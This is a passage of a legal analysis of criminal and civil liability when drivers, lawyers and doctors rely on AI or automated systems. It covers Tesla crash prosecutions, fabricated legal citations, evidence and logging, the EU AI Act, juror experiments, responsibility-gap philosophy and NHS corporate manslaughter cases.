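Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Los Angeles area on 29 December 2019. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane, keep its distance from cars ahead and change lanes, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

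*As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (The Star, 2023) reports that the case was believed to be the first in the United States in which prosecutors brought felony charges against a driver using a partially automated system. The charge was vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. In California, gross negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have known that the driving created a high risk of death or serious injury, so the prosecution need not prove that the driver knew it.

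Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, so no jury applied that test to him. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but his sentence included two years' probation and 90 days' house arrest, as CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reports. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune (2023).

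Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Associated Press that two conflicting arguments were both correct: people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but there was no evidence that Aziz Riad intended to kill anyone. The second argument supports a lighter sentence but is not a defence to the charge, because neither gross negligence nor recklessness requires an intention to kill. A better defence would have been that Autopilot had led him to trust it too much, but a driver can check for a red light without specialist skill or any knowledge of how Autopilot works.

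A more recent case may require a court to consider what a driver knew. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, which in Texas means recklessly causing a death. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, a Tesla system that requires supervision. According to an arrest affidavit, he said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 miles an hour, more than twice the speed limit, and nobody pressed the brake in the minute before the crash. He denied feeling ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

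Tesla disputes his account. One of its executives said the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. If so, the crash is hardly a case of relying on automation. If the driver's account is right, prosecutors could not base their case on the time he was unconscious, because he was not aware of any risk then. They would have to identify an earlier moment when he knew he was taking a substantial risk, perhaps when he turned his attention to the screen.

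The federal road safety regulator is also investigating the crash (Chen, 2026, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*). The victim's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging defective design (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The investigation and lawsuit may produce better evidence of what the car did.

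In all these driving cases, the law treated a human as responsible for watching the road. That would change in Great Britain if the authorities had approved the car as self-driving, because a statute gives the user of such a car immunity from many driving offences.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

A chatbot can give a lawyer a plausible but wrong answer, including the name of a case that does not exist. In this important respect, lawyers who rely on chatbots are closer to the CT doctor than the nurse or the drivers are.

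The High Court in London considered two cases involving false citations together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI to draft the document. The court did not accept her explanation and thought she had either used AI and denied it or included the false citations deliberately. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

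The judges had to decide whether to begin proceedings for contempt of court, for which a lawyer can go to prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer know the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough. A lawyer who gives the court a citation without caring whether it is real has no such belief, but one who foolishly believes it is real does.

The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her training and supervision. The solicitor's conduct did not meet the threshold because he had not known that the citations were false. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

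The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, took a similar approach later in 2025 in *MS (Bangladesh)*. A barrister had relied on a case that ChatGPT had invented. The tribunal referred him to his regulator but did not pursue contempt, because it accepted that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. His ignorance therefore helped him, as it would under a recklessness test, whereas under a negligence test it would have counted against him because a competent barrister would have known.

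If the contempt standard applied to the CT doctor, she would not be guilty in Variants 1 and 2, where she honestly believed the tool's report. She would probably not be guilty in Variant 3 either, unless her doubts were so strong that she no longer believed it. The law can be this lenient with careless lawyers because other sanctions are available, including costs orders and professional discipline. Doctors also face discipline, but when a patient dies, English law allows a conviction for gross negligence alone.

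Checking a citation is also much easier than checking a scan. A lawyer can search a database and find out within minutes whether a case exists, and the answer is rarely in doubt. An emergency doctor who opens a scan may still miss bleeding. So the legal profession can reasonably require lawyers to check every citation, while requiring doctors to check every scan would take more time and catch fewer mistakes.

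### How close these cases come to the CT case

The table compares the information available to each user. It omits the Texas case because the driver and Tesla disagree about what the system was doing.

| Person | Information from the system | What a check would have revealed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaught | At least five warnings about the drug | The wrong name on the vial | Convicted of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect |
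| Vasquez | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | A pedestrian crossing a lit road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Aziz Riad | Tesla's general instruction to supervise | A red light | Pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter |
| *Al-Haroun* solicitor | Invented cases that looked real | No record of the cases | Referred to his regulator, with no contempt proceedings |

Only the solicitor received a plausible false answer, and he was the only one of the four who ended up without a criminal conviction. But his case also had a much more demanding fault test than the others, and nobody had died, so the outcome does not show that courts are lenient towards people misled by AI.

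The nurse and the drivers most resemble the doctor in Variant 2, who left plain evidence unexamined. The doctor's position is still better than Vaught's, because the "no bleed" report supported what the doctor believed, while the cabinet's warnings contradicted what Vaught believed. A Tennessee jury might therefore acquit the doctor of both homicide charges, although the prosecution could compare the stiff neck and sudden headache in the notes to the warnings Vaught missed.

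None of the convictions matches Variant 1, because in each of them an ordinary check would probably have revealed the danger. None matches Variant 4 either, since Vaught bypassed a safeguard to get a drug she thought her patient needed, which is different from examining a recommendation and rejecting it for a clinical reason. Vasquez is the closest comparison for Variant 3, because she knew she was supervising an unfinished system. But her knowledge was general, while the CT doctor learned from the notice which kind of bleed the tool was likely to miss.

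The cases are also weak as precedents. Two ended in pleas, and a jury's verdict in Tennessee does not bind any other court. Prosecutors probably chose them because the carelessness was easy to explain to a jury. A phone playing a television show is the sort of detail the English prosecutor meant by "something 'dirty'". If prosecutors bring a first case against a doctor who followed AI advice, they are likely to choose one who ignored a warning, so the law reports may never include a doctor who checked carefully and was still misled.

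## Proving fault: records, expert evidence and jurors

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash to a tenth of a second because the test car had recorded what its software detected. A hospital may have no such record of what an AI tool showed a doctor. In the CT case, what the doctor saw, did and knew is given, but prosecutors at a real trial would have to prove all of it beyond reasonable doubt.

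### What the prosecution has to prove about the tool

The prosecution would need to show what the tool reported, whether a warning appeared beside the report, and when the report arrived, because a report that arrived after the doctor had sent the man home could not have influenced her. The prosecution would also need to show whether she opened the scan, which the hospital's imaging system may have logged.

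The prosecution would also need evidence of how the tool performs on other scans, because one wrong answer does not show how dangerous it was to rely on the tool. An expert could run it on scans of similar bleeds and count the misses. If it misses 10 out of 20, the best estimate is that it misses half of such bleeds, as in the earlier calculation for Variant 3. But with so few scans, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. On the earlier assumptions, that puts the man's risk of death between about 0.7% and 1.6%. The defence would ask how jurors can be sure the risk was serious when the expert's range is so wide.

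The prosecution may also need to show what the doctor knew about the tool's limits. Email records can show that the hospital sent her a notice, and perhaps that she opened it, but not that she understood it. Such records may be enough for gross negligence, but to prove recklessness the prosecution would want evidence such as a message in which she complained to a colleague that the tool kept missing bleeds.

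In the doctor's case, the prosecution does not have to explain why the tool was wrong. The question is whether the man would have lived if she had opened the scan, and the answer does not depend on how the tool works. The Law Commission warns that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is a serious problem in a case against a developer, where the question may be whether better training would have changed the output.

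The Law Commission also suggests that defendants might argue that an unpredicted output was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the link between their conduct and the harm. That argument should fail for the CT doctor, because the tool's mistake came before her decision.

The Law Commission also gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Nobody can tell whether it misclassified the child as rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner without him. A civil claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism, so the Commission sees a danger that every harm from AI will count as foreseeable. The stricter test of risk in gross negligence manslaughter reduces this problem.

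### Who can test the tool

Expert evidence about AI is expensive, and the Law Commission notes that developers may withhold technical details as trade secrets. The companies that supplied the data, the model and the surrounding software may also be in different countries. A language model's explanations of its own output are unreliable, so they cannot replace expert evidence.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an offender's complaint that he could not examine the method behind the risk score used at his sentencing, partly because the score came from public data and his own answers, and partly because the judge had not based the sentence on the score alone. One justice observed that when people asked how the system worked, "few answers were available". A doctor charged with manslaughter would have a stronger argument for disclosure, because the error rate of the tool she relied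 on could determine whether she is guilty at all.

The manufacturer knows the most about the tool, but it has a commercial reason to say that the tool worked as described and that the doctor misused it. The hospital may also prefer to blame her. She would therefore need her own expert, with enough access to run the tool rather than rely on its marketing material.

### When the tool has changed

Developers may retrain an AI system after hospitals start using it, so the version an expert tests may not be the one the doctor used. Suppose the man dies in February, the manufacturer updates the tool in March, and an expert runs his scan through it in November. If the new version reports "bleed", jurors may wrongly suspect that the doctor saw the same report and ignored it. If it reports "no bleed", that does not prove the old version did too.

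The expert needs an archived copy of the old version of the system with the hospital's settings. Even that may not be enough, because some systems can give different outputs for the same input. Berz mentions this as a possible reason not to rely on them.

An update could also weaken the case in Variant 3. If the manufacturer had released a new version after the notice but before the man arrived, the prosecution would have to prove that the flaw was still there. A doctor who honestly believed that the update had fixed it would have a good answer to a charge of recklessness, even if she was wrong.

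### When the logs are missing

Missing records usually help a criminal defendant, because she needs only a reasonable possibility that her account is true. If nobody can show whether the doctor in Variant 2 opened the scan, she can say that she looked and missed the blood. Misreading a scan is much harder to call gross negligence than never looking at it. In Variant 4, if there is no log, the doctor could say that the tool reported "no bleed", and the prosecution might be unable to prove that she overruled an alarm.

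But a missing log can also hurt an innocent doctor. In Variant 1, her best evidence is the tool's report. If the hospital has lost it and the updated tool finds the blood at once, some jurors may not believe her, even though she doesn't have to prove her innocence. An English judge can stop a prosecution if lost evidence makes a fair trial impossible, but this is rare.

A surviving log may still be inaccurate. English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Critics attacked that presumption after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using records from faulty accounting software. In the CT case, everyone agrees that the tool's answer was wrong, so the presumption could at most support the accuracy of the log.

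Civil courts can be much less forgiving about missing records. Berz argues that a judge may draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against the party that should have kept the evidence. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, by contrast, a missing telephone log did not support the inference the claimant wanted, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

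Berz draws two conditions for AI records from these cases. The evidence must be missing because someone breached a duty, and the duty must exist to protect the kind of information that is missing. If both are met, the claimant still has to prove the claim, but the court may accept weaker evidence from her. Berz thinks claimants will find it harder to argue that an AI error is itself evidence of fault, since even well-tested systems make mistakes and several organisations may share control over them.

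It would be unfair to apply the same reasoning to the doctor in a criminal trial, because the hospital usually keeps the logs and its failure to do so is not evidence of her guilt. English jurors may sometimes draw an inference from a defendant's silence, for instance if she relies at trial on a fact she did not mention to the police, but they cannot convict on that alone. If she had deleted the log herself, they could treat that as evidence against her. So one missing log could help the man's family win their claim against the hospital and also prevent the doctor's conviction.

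Berz recommends that clinicians record both the AI output and how they weighed it. This is good practice, but it carries a legal risk. The note "scan viewed, no blood seen" would protect the doctor, but "tool unreliable for this, too busy to check" would be close to a confession of recklessness.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require many of the records that a prosecutor would want. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Four articles matter most here:

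- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy and the conditions that may affect it.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months.

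These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date should apply to a bleed detector sold as a medical device.

Once the rules apply, breaching them will not automatically make anyone guilty of a homicide offence, but it could help to show carelessness. For example, a German court considering ordinary negligence could compare what the doctor did with the tool's instructions for use. If the instructions said that the tool often missed thin layers of blood, she would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known. If the manufacturer had not mentioned this flaw, the instructions would support her defence.

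Most of the duties in Article 26 fall on the hospital, so a breach is better evidence against the hospital than against the doctor. She might rely on the breach in her defence. If the hospital made her responsible for oversight without giving her training or time, her failure to catch the mistake looks less like her fault.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a homicide case, given how long prosecutors took to charge Vaught and Vasquez. Unless another law required the hospital to keep the logs longer, it could lawfully delete them before the police asked for them.

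The Act does not govern hospitals in England, but a manufacturer that sells the same tool there and in markets where the Act applies will probably supply similar instructions in both. An English prosecutor could use those instructions to show what a competent doctor should have known.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Even with complete records, jurors have to decide how much the tool's answer matters. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. The participants were 1,334 adults in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They read about two radiologists facing malpractice suits, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing signs of lung cancer.

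The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. One condition did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case. Its figures come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and, for the last row, Bettelheim.

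| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, so sharing a mistake with an AI did not clearly protect the radiologist. Contradicting a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

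The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative reports that are wrong, like the earlier figure of one wrong "no bleed" report in 150. Bettelheim reports that participants who knew how often the AI made mistakes were also easier on radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

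This works against the doctor in Variant 4, who overruled a correct report. The jurors' reaction is only partly prejudice, because an alarm gives a doctor a reason to look again. But jurors who know that the patient had a bleed can easily forget that the doctor didn't know this when she overruled the report. The doctor's lawyers should therefore tell them how often such alarms are false.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist works makes a difference. In the follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The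 others read that he had interpreted it alone first and then again with the AI.

In the single-reading group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the double-reading group. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions. Jurors in the double-reading group may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the radiologist had formed his own opinion.

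A recorded first reading would also help prove that a doctor looked at the scan. It is less certain to help her catch the AI's mistakes, since the dermatology physicians described earlier gave up correct answers even after committing to them. Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time to read everything twice.

### From a civil verdict to a criminal one

These scenarios were civil, and participants in the follow-up decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. A criminal jury would have to be sure that he had not, and then decide whether the failure was gross. Nobody asked the participants whether the mistake was "truly exceptionally bad", and many who would order compensation would presumably refuse to convict.

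They also gave individual opinions, whereas an English jury of twelve needs at least ten votes to convict. If twelve people voted independently at the rates in the brain bleed case, ten or more would initially side with the patient in about one jury in three when the AI had found the bleed, and in about one in fifty when the AI had missed it too. Real jurors discuss the evidence and influence each other, so this calculation does not predict verdicts, but it does show that a moderate change in individual opinion can make a large difference to a jury.

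In England, judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury, so jurors' attitudes to AI could decide a doctor's case mainly in criminal trials. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experts would judge a doctor differently from lay people. The final analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

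All participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. This question is close to the one in the *Bolam* test.

Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose received the lowest ratings. Americans gave them an average of 4.74, compared with 5.45 for doctors who accepted that advice. German physicians gave them 5.31, compared with 6.03. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to the doctor's rating. The American results matched those of an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2020).

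Even the lowest averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned, on average, towards thinking that a careful doctor could have made the decision, despite the harm to the patient. That view falls far short of a finding of gross negligence. The study also suggests that replacing jurors with medical experts would not stop doctors from being judged more harshly for rejecting sound AI advice.

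### Who gets the blame

Jurors in these experiments judged only the doctor. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that people place too much responsibility on the human operator because they think she controls the technology.

Two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in 2026, found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to take legal action, if AI had been involved than if only a human doctor had. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes both studies.

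In the second study, the AI either did the main task with limited oversight, produced an answer for the doctor to review, or gave advice that the doctor combined with her own independent assessment. People blamed the hospital significantly less under the last arrangement.

These results don't conflict, because the Johns Hopkins researchers compared doctors with institutions, while Choi and colleagues compared hospitals' blame with and without AI. Together they suggest that a hospital could protect its reputation by emphasising its doctors' role, but that this could leave the doctors with more of the blame when the tool is wrong.

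## Responsibility gaps and the liability of organisations

In Variant 1 of the CT case, the doctor had no reason to doubt the tool's "no bleed" report, and she would probably be innocent under every fault test. Some philosophers see deaths like this as a new moral problem, because a machine made the mistake and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Others worry that people will blame somebody anyway, usually the doctor.

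### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it and foresee how it would behave.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines usually can.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its maker and operator cannot fully predict or control it.
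4. Therefore, nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias thought that society had to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

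The CT tool is a weaker example than Sparrow's weapon because it only advises a doctor, who makes the decision. Matthias's third step also applies only partly to the tool. Anyone with good trial results could have estimated how many bleeds it would miss, even though nobody could have predicted that it would miss this man's. His argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning in use, because its past error rate may not reliably predict its future one.

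John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that when someone is wrongly harmed, people want to see a wrongdoer punished. A robot is not a suitable target, and its makers and users may not deserve punishment either. Danaher warned that people might find a scapegoat or lose confidence in a legal system that punishes nobody. He also saw an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to depend less on retribution.

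Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are several problems here. All four of their gaps could arise in the CT case:

- The culpability gap is the lack of anyone who deserves blame, as in Variant 1.
- The moral accountability gap is people's inability to explain what happened to those affected. The doctor cannot tell the man's widow why the tool reported "no bleed".
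- The public accountability gap is the same inability in public institutions, for instance when a coroner questions the hospital.
- The active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent it. Everyone at the hospital might assume that someone else is counting the tool's mistakes.

Convicting the doctor in Variant 2 would show there was no culpability gap in her case, but it would not close the other three gaps. The widow still would not know why the tool was wrong, and the hospital might still have nobody monitoring the tool.

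### Whether the gap matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking for reasons, demanding improvement and imposing sanctions. People can often do some of these even when no one fully controlled the outcome. His argument is persuasive about everyday morality but less helpful in a criminal court. A hospital manager can take responsibility for a death by apologising and changing the rules, but that does not make her guilty of a crime.

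In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not explained clearly enough when the gaps occur, and that even if they occur, it is not obvious why they should worry us.

The second challenge is persuasive in criminal law, where many deaths already have no offender. If a patient dies from a rare reaction to a properly tested and correctly prescribed drug, few people would think the law had failed because nobody went to prison. The death in Variant 1 looks much the same if the CT tool was well tested and the hospital used it properly.

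The comparison fails if a company or hospital could have prevented the death but organised its work so that no individual was at fault. The lack of a culprit would then be a reason to examine the organisation. Porter and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a system that it is hard to fairly hold any one of them responsible.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

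Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator who had little control over an accident can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design of the automated systems had contributed to their mistakes.

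The American prosecutions described earlier partly fit this pattern. Prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital that had set up her drug cabinet, and Vasquez but not Uber, which had turned off the car's emergency braking. But both women had some control, since Vaught could have read the label and Vasquez could have watched the road. An organisation can still escape blame it deserves when the operator also deserves some.

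Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that software companies use clinicians as a moral crumple zone, meaning that the doctor takes the blame if the system's advice is wrong. A company sells a system for its ability to do things that doctors can't, but describes the doctor as the one who makes the decision. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, IBM's cancer treatment system, made recommendations, not decisions.

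Smith and colleagues consider the reply that the doctor is in charge and that part of her job is to spot bad advice. A doctor can question a colleague about his reasoning, but she may have no way to examine an opaque system's. If she disagrees with the system, she can't tell whether it has made a mistake or noticed something she missed. They also reject the idea that the problem disappears because a doctor's employer usually pays the damages. A lawsuit can still harm her personally and professionally, and a developer that never has to pay has little reason to make its product safer than the market demands. They conclude that clinicians and developers should share moral responsibility.

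Their argument fits Variant 1 well, because the doctor could not have seen the blood. It is much weaker in Variant 2, where she could have checked the system's answer without understanding its reasoning. It also applies more to a system that recommends cancer treatments than to a bleed detector, because no scan will immediately show that a treatment was wrong.

The civil courts may not divide responsibility this way. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) expect that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent when defective software harms a patient. They suggest that lawmakers consider risk pooling, in which several parties share the cost of compensation. That might work well for damages, but defendants cannot share a prison sentence, so a criminal court must decide whether each one is guilty.

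Porter and colleagues offer a way to tell whether someone's job has turned her into a crumple zone. They say that a responsibility attached to a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with her other duties. Suppose a hospital tells its emergency doctors to check every scan the tool clears, but gives them neither training in reading scans nor time to do it. That duty is, at the least, not achievable, and it may also be incompatible with their other duties if checking scans keeps them from sicker patients.

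### What a hospital can foresee

An organisation can often foresee harm that would look remote to any one of its doctors. Suppose an NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, uses the tool each year on 10,000 patients like the man in Variant 1. On the earlier assumptions, 500 of them have a bleed, the tool misses 25, and ten die if nobody else checks their scans. Each time a doctor sends home a patient with a "no bleed" report, the risk that the patient will die is about 0.12%, but the trust can expect about ten deaths a year.

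Now suppose staff complain about the 950 false alarms, and the trust changes a setting to halve them. The tool then catches 90% of bleeds instead of 95%. It now misses 50 bleeds, and 20 patients die. Nobody could have predicted which patients would die, but whoever approved the change could have foreseen about ten extra deaths a year.

Matthias's argument is much less convincing when applied to the organisation. A trust chooses the tool, its settings and the rules for checking its results, and it can measure the outcomes. It therefore has a good deal of control and foresight, even if nobody can explain a particular output.

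This does not make the trust guilty whenever the tool misses a bleed. Doctors miss bleeds too, and a trust that adopts a tool because it reduces total misses has acted well, even though some patients will still die. The trust's conduct is harder to defend if it accepted ten more deaths to save staff some inconvenience, or never tried to find out what the change would do.

A changed setting could also make causation easier to prove than it is for most human mistakes. An expert could run the dead patient's scan through an archived copy of the tool at both settings. If only the old setting detected the bleed, the change explains why the tool missed it. The prosecution would still have to prove that the doctor would have acted on an alarm and that treatment would have saved the patient.

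One philosophical objection to blaming the trust is that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. Porter and colleagues adopt this view as a simplification, though they accept that institutions can be morally responsible. On a strict version of the view, a trust cannot be to blame if none of its members is, so blaming the trust would not fill a true responsibility gap. But ten managers can each make a small, excusable mistake and together run a dangerous service. Punishing any one manager for the whole failure would be unfair, whether we call it the trust's own fault or a combination of small individual faults.

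### Corporate manslaughter

In the UK, an organisation can commit corporate manslaughter (called corporate homicide in Scotland) under a 2007 statute that came into force in April 2008. Before then, English prosecutors had to find a person senior enough to count as the organisation's "directing mind" and prove that person guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. This was possible for a small firm with one boss, but almost impossible for a large organisation where many people shared decision-making.

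*Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)*, an article by the barristers Sikand and Briggs, sets out what the prosecution must now prove. The organisation must have owed the dead person a relevant duty of care, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. The way it managed or organised its activities must have caused the death and amounted to a gross breach of that duty, meaning conduct far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must also have been a substantial element of the breach. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in actually running it.

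A jury deciding whether the breach was gross must consider how serious it was and how much risk of death it created. The jury may also consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged or tolerated the failure, which could matter a great deal if a whole emergency department had stopped opening scans.

Sikand and Briggs counted 40 prosecutions by June 2025, 32 of which ended in convictions. Most defendants were small companies. In 2026, Bennett and Alghrani reported in *Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* that no court had convicted an NHS trust of the offence.

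They attribute much of this to the senior-management test. When the statute was still a draft, a parliamentary committee gave the example of a death caused by the most senior people at a factory. The company would be liable if that factory was its whole business, but might escape liability if it owned ten, because the same people might no longer count as its senior management. A trust with several hospitals is more like the company with ten factories.

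Prosecutors have charged only two NHS trusts with corporate manslaughter. The first case followed the death of Frances Cappuccini after a caesarean section in 2012. The prosecution said that Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust had appointed one anaesthetist without suitable experience, failed to supervise him, and recruited another without a formal interview. Mr Justice Coulson ruled that the prosecution did not have to name the individual managers at fault, only the lowest tier of senior management that was to blame. But he later stopped the case, holding that the alleged failures were "nowhere near" serious enough to be criminal.

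That ruling would help a trust accused of choosing a tool badly. If appointing an anaesthetist without a formal interview was nowhere near gross, it would be difficult to convict a trust for buying an approved bleed detector without first testing it on local patients.

Two care home companies, by contrast, have pleaded guilty. In one case, Frances Norris, a 93-year-old resident with dementia, died after staff put her in a scalding bath. According to Sikand and Briggs, the company had not followed guidance on safe hot water and had no proper bathing policy or staff training. A court fined it £1.04 million. A trust that introduced an AI tool without a policy on checking its results or staff training would have failed in a similar way, although the danger of very hot water is much more obvious than that of a tool that catches 95% of bleeds.

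### The Goodmayes Hospital verdicts

North East London NHS Foundation Trust was the second trust to face the charge. In July 2015 Alice Figueiredo, aged 22, took her own life while detained on a psychiatric ward at Goodmayes Hospital. In the preceding months she had repeatedly tried to harm herself with plastic bags, many of them from a shared toilet on the ward. The trust did not permanently remove the bags or keep the toilet locked.

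Prosecutors charged the trust with corporate manslaughter, the ward manager, Benjamin Aninakwa, with gross negligence manslaughter, and both with health and safety offences. After a trial of more than seven months, the jury acquitted both defendants of manslaughter in June 2025 but convicted them of the health and safety offences. Crown Office Chambers' *NHS Trust Acquitted of Corporate Manslaughter* (2025), a notice from the trust's barristers, reports that the jury acquitted the trust unanimously.

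Bennett and Alghrani treat the case as evidence of how hard it is to connect failures on a ward to senior management. They may be right, but the verdict does not prove it. The sentencing remarks in *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) describe a serious dispute about whether a bag had contributed to the death. The pathologist thought it had, but accepted that he could not rule out another cause. The judge could not be sure, and said that the jury's reasons for the acquittals could only be conjecture.

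The case also shows how an organisation can fail to learn about a danger. Staff were supposed to file a report whenever a patient harmed herself. Three witnesses counted the incidents differently, but their figures suggest that staff reported only between about 11% and 25% of them. In February 2015 the trust also started a review of plastic bags, but it did not cover whether patients had used them to harm themselves, and it led to nothing further after mid-March.

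A hospital trust that relies on doctors to report an AI tool's mistakes could have the same problem. If doctors reported one missed bleed in eight, a trust whose tool had missed 40 would know of only five. Doctors who had trusted the tool would never learn of many misses, because the patient might go to another hospital or die at home. A trust could reduce this problem by having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared scans.

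### Health and safety offences

The charges that succeeded in the Goodmayes case are much easier to prove than manslaughter. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not expose patients and other members of the public to risk. The prosecution does not have to prove a gross breach, a failure by senior management, or that anyone died as a result. Once the prosecution proves there was a risk, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. The offence involves less moral luck than manslaughter, because creating the risk is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

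Under the same Act, an employee also commits an offence if she fails to take reasonable care for people affected by her work, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. This could in principle apply to the doctor in Variant 2. A prosecutor would not have to show that her negligence was gross or that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, so *Rose* would not clearly protect her. But the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, has generally left questions of clinical judgment to other regulators.

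The judge gave Aninakwa a six-month suspended sentence and 300 hours of unpaid work. He was sure that Aninakwa had foreseen the risk or, failing that, had been so negligent in informing himself that it amounted to wilful blindness. This finding affected the sentence, but the offence did not require it.

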